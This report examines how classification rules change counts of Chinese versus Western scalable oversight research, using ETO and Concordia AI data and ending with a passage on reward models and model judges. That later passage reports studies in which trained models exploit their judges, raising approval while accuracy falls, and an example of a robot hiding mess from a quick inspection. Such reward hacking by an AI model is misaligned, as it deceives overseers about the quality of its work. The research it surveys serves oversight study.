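# How classification rules change the measured gap in Chinese scalable oversight research

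## What scalable oversight is and what a Chinese gap would mean

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers at American institutions introduced the term in 2016, and Chinese laboratories and universities now publish on it too. The field's main techniques also make AI models more capable, and many papers use them only for that purpose. The size of any gap between Chinese and Western output therefore depends on which of those papers one counts.

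Suppose, for example, that a developer asks an AI agent to rebuild her company's payment system, and an hour later it returns 30,000 changed lines for her approval. Reading them properly would take her weeks. She can instead run the tests (some of which the agent wrote), read a sample of the files, or ask a second model to look for faults, but a subtle flaw may slip past all of these checks. If the agent's maker then uses approvals like hers to train the next version, that version will learn from whatever she missed.

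She has too much code to check, and she may not understand parts of it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates these problems as the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent complexity of what AI systems do. Over time, the meaning of "scalable oversight" has largely shifted from the first problem to the second.

### From expensive checks to impossible ones

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of them, called "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body, arises when a designer can evaluate the true objective but it is impractical to do so often. In the paper's example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants a user who would still be happy with the result after inspecting it for hours, but during training can only check quickly for visible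 dirt. A robot trained on those quick checks may learn to hide the mess under the rug instead of cleaning it up.

For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and must use the rest to learn almost as well as if it had seen every reward. One way to do this is to train a second model to predict the missing rewards. The paper also suggested distant supervision, where people supply noisy hints or aggregate facts instead of individual judgements. It said that progress on semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful whether or not anyone cared about safety, so scalable oversight has overlapped with capabilities research since the term was introduced.

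By 2021 the emphasis had started to shift from saving human effort to safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still recommends semi-supervised learning as a first step, partly because it saves data. But for artificial general intelligence, it treats oversight as a safety problem, because designers might be unable to tell whether such a system was serving or deceiving them.

Most later papers cite the definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which describes scalable oversight as the problem of overseeing AI models that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". No model did so across the board in 2022, so the team at the AI company Anthropic used an earlier proposal called sandwiching to study the problem early. Researchers pick a task on which a model is already better than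 ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end.

In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Ten participants, five per task, answered either specialist exam questions or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, with an unreliable AI assistant to chat with. With its help, they beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task. The researchers also dropped one participant from each task for performing too well, since keeping them would have undermined the premise that the overseer lacks something the model has. On the exam questions, the dropped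 participant scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four.

Later descriptions of the field do not require a human overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed those of "a human (or otherwise weak) evaluator". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones.

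The older concern with quantity persists in *LLM Wardens* (2026), which describes the challenge as one of both volume and difficulty. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which sets the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side, reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. If that is right, the developer with 30,000 lines to approve is a better example of why researchers work on scalable oversight than of the work they do.

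In this report, scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. This is closer to the 2022 definition than to the 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, and the choice affects which papers are counted. For example, a paper on cutting the cost of labels that any person could supply fits the 2016 definition but not this one.

### The techniques and their second use

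Most empirical work on scalable oversight uses a few techniques, each of which also appeals to people who only want a better model.

A reward model scores outputs, usually to train another model. It applies a limited number of human judgements to far more outputs than people could read, and its scores also push the trained model towards better answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, under scalable oversight, but notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code generation. Developers also compete on capability in those fields.

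A model judge is a language model used to grade or compare outputs. It can stand in for a human reviewer, or serve as the weak overseer that decides between two stronger models in a debate. A developer with no interest in oversight can also use one to pick the best of many candidate answers or the best training examples.

In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own output, either to point them out to an overseer, which makes the overseer's job easier, or to correct them, which also raises the model's test scores. *The Oversight Game* (2025) accordingly describes constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback according to written principles, as enabling "self-supervised improvement".

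Weak supervision means training on labels that are less reliable than researchers would like. The most relevant version here is weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and measure how far it outperforms the weaker one. This simulates people training a system more capable than they are. Training this way would also save a company the cost of expert labels.

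Researchers dispute how much this overlap should count against the field. Casper and Mindermann state that scalable oversight techniques are "not uniquely useful for safety" and could help developers build systems that people can no longer monitor. They warn against safetywashing, the use of safety as a motive for work that brings no net safety benefit. *Safetywashing* (2024) presents a sharper objection, that scalable oversight is generic "late-stage capabilities" work because getting superhuman systems to do what people want is the next bottleneck developers will face. It also presents the opposing argument, that nobody could supervise a superhuman system without such methods, and classes both as "dubious intuitive arguments".

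Excluding every paper that improves a model's performance would be too strict, because it would remove much of the core literature along with the papers that inflate the count. Bowman and colleagues say that scalable oversight techniques in general aim to improve a model's capability "and, especially, its alignment", meaning its readiness to apply that capability to the goals people choose.

### Four rules for counting a paper

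Counting requires some other test. Four are worth comparing, and their names were coined for this reference.

- Term rule: count a paper if it uses the field's own vocabulary, such as "scalable oversight" or "superalignment".
- Aim rule: count a paper if its authors state an oversight or safety aim.
- Setting rule: count a paper if it tests an overseer that is weaker than the system it supervises, or unable to check the answer directly.
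- Technique rule: count every paper on judges, reward models, critique or weak supervision.

Under the setting rule, the overseer in an experiment must be unable to look up the answer, though the researcher may be able to. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight methods are hard to verify because people struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for them. Experimenters address this by using tasks whose answers they know and withholding those answers from the overseer.

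In a hypothetical paper, a university group in Hangzhou and a Chinese internet company train a critic model with 7 billion parameters to comment on code written by a model ten times its size. The critic cannot run the code. The larger model revises its code using the comments, and its success rate on a set of programming problems rises from 52% to 60%. The introduction discusses only better code generation.

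The table gives the classification of this paper and of two variants. The first variant adds one sentence to the introduction: "Such critics could contribute to scalable oversight of superhuman systems." The second keeps the original introduction but uses a critic that is larger than the coding model and can run the tests.

| Rule | Original paper | One sentence added | Larger critic that can run the tests |
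|---|---|---|---|
| Term | No | Yes | No |
| Aim | No | Arguable | No |
| Setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technique | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The added sentence doesn't change the experiment, but it makes the paper count under the term rule and perhaps under the aim rule, since readers are likely to disagree about whether one sentence amounts to an aim. If Chinese groups write such sentences less often than Western groups doing the same experiments, a count under either rule will record this difference in wording as a gap in research. This is still a conjecture, but it could be tested.

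The technique rule has the opposite weakness. It counts the third version of the paper, which is ordinary product engineering, so a country with a large AI industry could appear strong in safety research it never did.

The rules do not run from strict to loose, with each count containing the one before. *The Oversight Game* presents itself as a contribution to oversight and safety, so it passes the term and aim rules. But it would probably fail the technique rule, because it studies when a human should step in, which it treats as a game between the human and an agent. The invented paper fails the term and aim rules but passes the technique rule. Two counts could therefore reach the same total while sharing few papers.

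### What "gap" can mean

Even with a settled list of papers, "China lags" could mean several things.

The simplest measure of a gap is the number of papers. It is also the measure most sensitive to the size of a country's research system, so one might prefer the share of a country's AI research that goes to scalable oversight. The two measures can rank countries differently. Suppose country A publishes 60 scalable oversight papers out of 30,000 on AI, and country B publishes 80 out of 50,000. B is ahead by 20 papers, but A devotes 0.20% of its AI research to the field and B only 0.16%. The number of papers is the better measure of how much oversight research the world gets from each country, while the share suits questions about priorities.

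Influence is harder to measure. Possible proxies include citations and whether AI companies use the methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, but Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. These statements can both be true if the first concerns formal protocols such as debate and the second covers any use of one model to monitor another. In that case, measuring influence by use depends on how scalable oversight is defined, just as counting papers does.

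Delay is the time between a topic's first appearance in the West and Chinese researchers taking it up, and it depends heavily on the starting point. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a paper that combined debate with weak-to-strong generalization. The paper came nearly seven years after Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, but only about a year after weak-to-strong generalization was introduced. Neither figure is a proper estimate of the delay, because earlier Chinese papers on either topic would shorten it.

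A country could be behind on one of these measures and level or ahead on another. A figure for the gap between Chinese and Western output therefore means little without its measure, whether that is papers, share, influence or time.

### Who says that China lags

No one appears to have published a count specifically of Chinese scalable oversight research. Existing counts cover AI safety as a whole, and the few statements about this field are mostly made in passing.

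The best known comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks Chinese safety research. Its slide report *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) found "some preliminary attempts towards scalable oversight". As evidence, the slide cites only papers by Yang Yaodong of Peking University on weak-to-strong correction and on sociotechnical alignment, which concerns broader social questions. Of these topics, only weak-to-strong correction is plainly about oversight in the sense used here.

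Concordia did not compare Chinese research with Western research, so its "preliminary" does not mean "behind the West". Its dataset included only papers with substantial Chinese contributions that studied frontier models (mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research). Concordia acknowledged that this left out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, which matters for scalable oversight because a small model often serves as the overseer. The report's breakdown by topic also could not show how much scalable oversight work there was, because it included that work under alignment. The one direction Concordia singled out as relatively lacking in China was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

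A year later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on the first quarter of 2025, gave scalable oversight its own heading and described two papers. One was the DAMO Academy paper, which reported that a debate between two strong models can help a weak model become a better supervisor. In the other, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu had people judge critiques of an answer, and critiques of those critiques, instead of the answer itself. They found that judging a critique of a critique was often easier and more accurate than judging the answer directly, although current models struggled to do the same with their own work. Both papers would easily pass the term rule and the aim rule, so some Chinese groups were using the field's own vocabulary by early 2025. The newsletter doesn't show how many, because Concordia was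 picking out noteworthy papers, and it again drew no comparison with the West.

The closest thing to a denial of the gap concerns AI safety research as a whole. After two weeks in China in July 2026, the podcaster Nathan Labenz argued in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) that Chinese and American output of AI safety papers now differs by multiples rather than orders of magnitude, and that many Chinese papers closely match Western ones. He took the Chinese figure from Concordia's database, but the American figure is his own, very wide estimate. The papers he names cover topics such as self-replication, deception, robustness and interpretability, and none has oversight in its title. His argument is some evidence against a vast lag in safety research overall. It does little to settle whether there is a gap in scalable oversight, since a country can be strong in safety research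 overall and still do little work in one part of it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus names scalable oversight as a research area, and its contributors include people from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba and Huawei. They contributed as individuals, and agreeing that a topic matters is not the same as publishing on it, but their participation makes it hard to argue that the idea is unfamiliar to Chinese researchers.

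Concordia in 2024 and 2025 and Labenz in 2026 neither claim nor specifically deny that Chinese scalable oversight research lags behind Western work. The phrase "preliminary attempts" describes the research as it stood in the spring of 2024, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of the full report on 14 July 2026.

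## What existing counts of AI safety research include and show

Two organisations supply most of the figures on how much AI safety research China produces. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts articles from every country under one broad definition. Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers and defines safety much more narrowly. Both counts include scalable oversight research, but ETO has no separate category for it, and Concordia had none in its 2024 edition.

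### ETO's figures for the United States and China

ETO found 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. The American total is about 1.75 times the Chinese one. Germany came third with 2,588 and the United Kingdom fourth with 2,471.

If "Western" includes Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, France and Italy as well as the United States, the Western total is 21,766 articles, or 3.2 times the Chinese total. The true ratio is somewhat lower, because an article with authors in two of these countries is counted twice.

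ETO also lists highly cited articles, which its earlier reports define as the tenth of each year's articles with the most citations.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Highly cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Share of world's highly cited articles | 30% | 16% |
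| Citations per highly cited article | 235.3 | 171.8 |

Whether China is behind in influence depends on which of these rows one uses. American articles average about 35% more citations than Chinese ones, but nearly equal shares reach the top tenth (13.9% of American articles and 13.5% of Chinese ones).

Part of the difference in average citations may come from age. Chinese output grew much faster over the period, so a larger share of Chinese articles is recent and has had less time to collect citations. Counting articles in the top tenth avoids this problem, because each article is compared only with others from the same year. But age probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Among highly cited articles, the American ones average 235 citations and the Chinese ones 172, which suggests that the United States produces more of the few most widely cited articles.

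The growth figures are a better guide to today's gap than the six-year total, which gives 2019 as much weight as 2024 even though the two countries were much further apart in 2019. If growth means the change in yearly output, and output rose at a steady rate in each country, the United States would have gone from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,100. The ratio of American to Chinese output would then have fallen from 3.3 to 1.2, while the ratio for the whole period is 1.75. Real growth was less even, so these yearly numbers are only illustrative, but any path that fits ETO's growth rates ends with a much smaller American lead than it began with.

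### What ETO counts as AI safety

How much of this is relevant to scalable oversight depends on ETO's definition of AI safety research, which covers work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by this definition, and ETO trained a classifier to label the rest. This is partly why ETO calls its figures estimates.

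The definition is deliberately broad. It covers robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability, bias, testing in deployment, the training of people who use AI, and research on AI systems that can work effectively with people or other non-AI agents. Under this definition, an engineer who makes a car's vision system work in snow is doing AI safety research, and so is a statistician who removes illegal discrimination from credit scoring.

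Three further topics on ETO's list are close to scalable oversight: alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring and control of AI systems, and reward specification, which includes ways of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people have stated badly or not at all. A paper testing whether debate helps a weak judge would probably count as alignment research, and one on using a model to watch another model as monitoring. However, the totals would not separate either paper from those on snow and credit scoring.

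ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so its count would probably exclude the 2016 paper that introduced the term "scalable oversight". Papers that mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify. This could remove some of the conceptual work on oversight, most of which seems to come from Western authors, although nobody has measured how much.

ETO also requires safety to be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. In the invented example of the Hangzhou critic model, the added sentence about superhuman systems would not qualify the paper. ETO would probably exclude the paper anyway, because it treats articles that justify their work by benchmark gains as less likely to qualify. ETO's definition is therefore closest to the aim rule, but it covers all of AI safety and requires more than a stated aim.

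Most of the research that ETO's definition captures seems to fall outside scalable oversight. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, lists notable clusters of articles on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on), but none on scalable oversight. The clusters predate most research on overseeing large language models, so a list for 2024 might look different. Even so, the American lead in ETO's data could come more from research on fairness and robustness than from scalable oversight.

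### Why the American share fell by half

ETO has published country shares for three overlapping periods, which seem to show a collapse in the American share when compared side by side. The figures for 2018 to 2023 come from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The worldwide total for 2019 to 2024 is this report's own calculation from the country shares.

| Years covered | Articles worldwide | American share | Chinese share | American share of highly cited | Chinese share of highly cited |
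|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The American share fell from 40% to 21% while the Chinese share stayed at 12%. Read literally, the table would mean that American output fell from 3.3 to 1.75 times Chinese output within two annual updates.

Changes in research alone cannot explain the drop in the count of American articles. A 30% share of 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but ETO lists 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Because the two periods share five years, the total could fall only if American researchers published about 1,700 fewer articles in 2024 than in 2018. But ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Both could be true only if American output had been far higher in 2018 than in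 2019, which is hard to believe of a fast-growing field.

More likely, ETO changed how it produced the numbers. It may have revised its collection of articles, its classifier or its information about where authors work. Some articles lack that information, and the shares also depend on whether ETO counts those articles in the total. The wording of the rules also changed, from articles with English titles or abstracts in the first report to articles with both in the second.

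In its second report, ETO says that American authors dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones and that this may not be meaningful. But in its published figures for highly cited articles, the American share fell by 14 points while the European share rose by two. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones.

Comparisons between countries within one edition are safer, because ETO applied the same method to every country that year. In every edition, the United States comes first and China second, both overall and among highly cited articles. In the two earlier reports, safety makes up about 2% of all AI research, and Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI research generally. ETO's evidence therefore suggests a Chinese lag in AI safety as a whole when measured by share of effort, which the previous section separated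 from the number of papers. ETO excludes articles published only in Chinese, which makes that lag look larger than it is by an unknown amount.

### Concordia's count of frontier safety papers

Concordia AI instead asks how much Chinese research addresses the risks of the most advanced AI. Its report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, follows the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit in focusing on highly capable general-purpose models and on specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It gives GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of models capable enough to count, and GPT-3 as one that is not. This focus would exclude most research on robust vision systems for cars and fair credit scoring, which ETO includes.

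Concordia also excludes military weapons and most of AI security (protecting models and data from theft or tampering). Excluding security matters more in China than elsewhere because the usual Chinese term, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security, so a search for it would return many papers about protecting data. Concordia keeps topics where safety and security overlap, such as the robustness of large models to hostile inputs.

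Concordia requires a substantial Chinese contribution, which is also stricter than ETO's requirement of at least one author at a Chinese organisation.

The two definitions give very different totals for Chinese AI safety research. Concordia reported an average of about 6 papers a month for the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month for the next six. That is roughly 130 papers in 13 months, or about 120 a year. ETO's Chinese total averages more than 1,100 a year, which is more than nine times as many.

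#### Where oversight papers went

In the 2024 edition, Concordia sorted its papers into six research directions, adapted from work by the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Alignment covers controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society. Robustness covers resistance to outside disturbances, and systemic safety covers wider problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. The other three are forms of monitoring. They are evaluations for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, and a category for other monitoring work that includes hidden triggers and calibration.

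Alignment was the largest direction. It included weak-to-strong correction, which Concordia described as a step towards scalable oversight, but also making models forget harmful knowledge, testing whether values carry over between languages, and aligning groups of agents with social norms.

Concordia also included work that it did not label as scalable oversight but some people would. One example is a preprint from Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy on improving constitutional AI. The researchers built a library of safety guidelines and combined the relevant ones with a model's inputs. Concordia presents this preprint separately from the weak-to-strong work. It also says that Chinese alignment research had moved beyond improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's preferences between outputs. Under the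 technique rule, the reward-model papers would count, and the constitutional AI paper probably would if its model critiques outputs. Under the term rule, all of these papers would count only if they used the field's vocabulary.

Some relevant papers may be in categories other than alignment. For example, a study of whether a model judge detects dangerous behaviour could reasonably count as monitoring. Anyone who wants an oversight figure from the 2024 data would therefore have to read more than the alignment papers.

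#### Growth since 2023

According to Cognitive Revolution, Concordia's database was gaining about 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. That is three to four times the rate in early 2024 and eight to ten times the rate in mid-2023.

Labenz describes the rise as more than tenfold, from "just a couple papers a month" in 2023. That starting figure is lower than Concordia's average of 6. He may have meant the first months of the year, which the 2024 dataset does not cover, or he may have been speaking loosely. The growth is large either way, but the multiple depends heavily on a small starting number.

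The growth may also reflect changes in what counts as a frontier model. GPT-3.5 was close to the best model available in early 2023, but by 2026 ordinary university groups could work with much stronger ones. If Concordia kept its threshold fixed, many papers would now qualify simply because they used a current model. If it raised the threshold as models improved, the earlier and later figures are easier to compare.

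Concordia has changed its rules before. It listed 13 key Chinese research groups in AI safety in October 2023 but only 11 in May 2024, although the number of papers had more than doubled. The list shrank because Concordia raised its threshold for inclusion, requiring each group to have a senior researcher behind at least three frontier safety papers. It removed five groups for having too few relevant publications, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. Concordia said the number of Chinese groups interested in safety had nevertheless grown.

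The papers come largely from institutions that also do much work outside safety. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published by ChinaTalk, reports that the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database. The lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops the InternLM family of language models. ChinaTalk finds the same mixture at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and argues that independent safety organisations in China have almost no money. Affiliation is therefore a poor guide to the purpose of scalable oversight research. A paper on reward models from Shanghai AI Lab could come from its safety programme, from the people building its next model, or from both.

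Concordia AI's 2026 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, and the website released with it lets readers search the underlying database of papers and research groups. This makes the website a practical starting point for counting oversight papers. At 50 to 60 papers a month, the database grows by 600 to 720 a year, which a small team could read and sort.

### The missing Western figure

Concordia counts only Chinese papers, so its numbers alone cannot show a gap. According to the transcript, Labenz asked Claude and a second AI model for a rough American figure to compare with Concordia's 50 to 60 papers a month. Both models' estimates came with the caveat that the answer depended on what he wanted to count. The estimates ranged from 50 papers a month to a couple of hundred, or perhaps a few hundred, for the United States or the English-speaking world.

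Labenz says that his estimate is rough and that counting papers is not a great measure. But his conclusion that the two countries are "multiples" apart is stronger than his estimate supports. At the low end of his range, 50 papers a month, the United States would be level with China or slightly behind, while at the high end, 300, it would be five or six times ahead.

More seriously, the two sides of the comparison follow different rules. Concordia's figure includes only papers that are on frontier models and have a substantial Chinese contribution, while nobody knows what the AI models included in theirs. Mixing definitions can greatly change the measured gap. ETO's broad definition gives an average of about 164 American articles a month and 94 Chinese ones, a ratio of 1.75. Comparing the 164 with Concordia's 50 to 60 would instead put the United States about three times ahead. The periods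 also differ, so this comparison is only an illustration.

A sound comparison would apply Concordia's rules to Western papers, but no one appears to have done so. It would take longer to read the papers, because American and British researchers publish far more on frontier models, and someone would have to decide what counts as a "substantial" American contribution.

Two Western surveys sort safety research by topic, but neither compares countries. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, mapped safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It placed scalable oversight within a wider category called "enhancing human feedback", which also includes improvements to the ordinary use of human preferences in training. The 2025 "Shallow review of technical AI safety" divides the field more finely and lists weak-to-strong generalization and debate as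 separate research agendas. A paper on a better reward model could therefore count towards the same total as a debate experiment under the first scheme, but not under the second. The 2024 mapping also covers only three companies, at a time when language models were much weaker, and leaves out the universities and non-profit groups where much Western safety research takes place.

### From AI safety to scalable oversight

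ETO's ratio of 1.75 could serve as a first guess for scalable oversight if American and Chinese safety researchers devoted the same share of their work to the topic. The ratio for oversight papers is the ratio for safety papers multiplied by the ratio of those shares, and small differences between the shares have large effects.

Suppose 1% of the American safety articles in ETO's data, or about 118, concern scalable oversight. The table shows the results for three different Chinese shares. All the percentages are invented.

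| Share of Chinese safety articles on oversight | Chinese oversight articles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34 | United States ahead by 3.5 times |
| 1% | 68 | United States ahead by 1.75 times |
| 2% | 135 | China slightly ahead |

All three cases fit ETO's published totals equally well. Scalable oversight is probably too small a part of the field to affect those totals noticeably. Even if it made up 1% of all 56,000 articles, and all 560 of those articles had American authors and no Chinese ones, removing them would lower the American lead only from 1.75 to 1.66.

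There are reasons to expect either American or Chinese safety research to put more emphasis on scalable oversight. The term and several of the main methods came from American companies and the researchers around them, so American safety research may lean towards oversight. But Chinese safety research was already concentrated on alignment in Concordia's 2024 data, and most oversight work would fall in that category. That concentration may come from Concordia counting only papers on frontier models, which excludes much of the robustness and fairness research that makes up ETO's total.

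Estimating how much each country's safety research emphasizes oversight would require sampling safety papers from each country under one definition and checking which ones address oversight. The sample would still miss papers absent from safety databases because their authors presented them as ordinary machine learning. Papers on reward models and model judges are the most likely to be missing, since developers everywhere use both to improve their products.

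## Reward models and model judges

Whether a paper on reward models or model judges counts as scalable oversight research depends on details of its experiments, such as which model graded which and whether anyone tested how the grading fails.

### From pairs of answers to a score

The usual training data for a reward model is a set of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. The model gives each answer a single number. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 paper on reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, sets out the standard method. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

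P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the formula gives A a 62% chance of being the preferred answer. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.47. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 0.97, and training pushes the two scores harder in the other direction. Once A leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and a label for A produces a loss of only 0.13, so training on that pair changes the model little. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

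The training formula is the same whether people, a stronger model or a weaker model chose between the answers. Two papers with identical training code can therefore differ in whether they study oversight.

### Judges that write before they score

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of reward model scalar, meaning that it outputs a score without a written explanation. Generative reward models instead write a critique, and a program extracts the scores from it. The paper also separates pointwise models, which score each answer, from pairwise models, which select the better of two. The Bradley–Terry model is scalar and pointwise, while the usual model judge, which is asked which of two answers is better, is generative and pairwise.

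Generative reward models and model judges are hard to distinguish. Researchers tend to call a model a "reward model" when they use its scores to train another model and a "judge" when they use its scores to rank finished models, but the same model can do both.

Writing a critique before scoring also makes it useful to score the same answer more than once. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a generative model can write a different critique on each attempt and reach a different score. Suppose three attempts give answer A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and answer B scores of 7, 8 and 5. The first attempt is a tie, but the totals favour A by 21 to 20. The drawback is that generative models run much more slowly than scalar models of the same size.

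### How training exploits a judge

Training a model on a judge's scores makes the kinds of answer that score well more common, including any wrong answers that the judge scores highly. Raising the reward by exploiting these scoring errors, without getting better at the task, is called reward hacking.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and rewarded them only for a judge's approval. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the solution.

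Wang tried 12 pairings of model and judge. None raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge's errors had prevented that model from improving more. The smaller model did not clearly improve under either reward.

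In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model it graded, so a judge can be exploited even when it isn't weaker than the model. Researchers disagree about whether weaker judges are exploited more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) say in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that they are. Wang found that judges were exploited less when they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but 12 pairings were too few to separate this from the effect of the gap between judge and model.

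The dispute affects which papers are relevant to oversight. Experiments with large but flawed judges are also good evidence about weak overseers if the judge's own quality matters most, but much poorer evidence if the capability gap between the judge and the model it judges matters more.

### What would make a paper oversight research

The clearest sign that a paper on model judges is scalable oversight research is a judge weaker than the model it judges. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of the smaller Flash Lite, to imitate one generation of AI supervising the next. When the judge worked alone, accuracy on competition-style mathematics peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while reward kept rising. In a second version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy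 then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%.

The judge never saw the known answers to these problems. Apart from that last comparison, the researchers used those answers only to measure how wrong the judge was, so the experiment still tests an overseer that cannot check the answer.

A paper can also contribute to oversight by testing whether a model can manipulate or exploit its judge, or by measuring whether a judge's output helps people supervise. Bowman and colleagues took the second approach in 2022, comparing people's scores with and without an AI assistant.

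At the other extreme, a strong model grades weaker ones. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes this as the usual arrangement when developers use judges to align models, with large models supplying preference data for smaller ones. Such a judge saves the cost of human labels or ranks chatbots without volunteers, but the people involved could still assess the systems themselves. The same is true of a reward model used only to raise scores on mathematics problems that a program could mark.

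Supplying a training signal does not by itself determine how a paper is classified. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much scalable oversight research also produces training signals.

### Judges built to grade well

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) developed *JudgeLM*, an early Chinese judge model, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They wanted a cheap, private and reproducible alternative to GPT-4 for grading chatbots. They gathered 105,000 tasks, paired answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores. They then trained models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. Without reference answers, the largest model agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of test pairs. The smallest graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight processors.

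JudgeLM's full title calls its models "scalable judges", but "scalable" here means that they are fast, cheap to run and improve with more parameters and data, not that they can supervise more capable systems. Zhu and colleagues built JudgeLM on Vicuna, one of the model families whose answers it graded, and used GPT-4, which was stronger than either, as its teacher.

Some of the work would still be useful to an overseer. Judges often have position bias, meaning their verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Adding swapped copies of the training pairs raised the share of consistent verdicts from 73% to 79% for a small version of JudgeLM.

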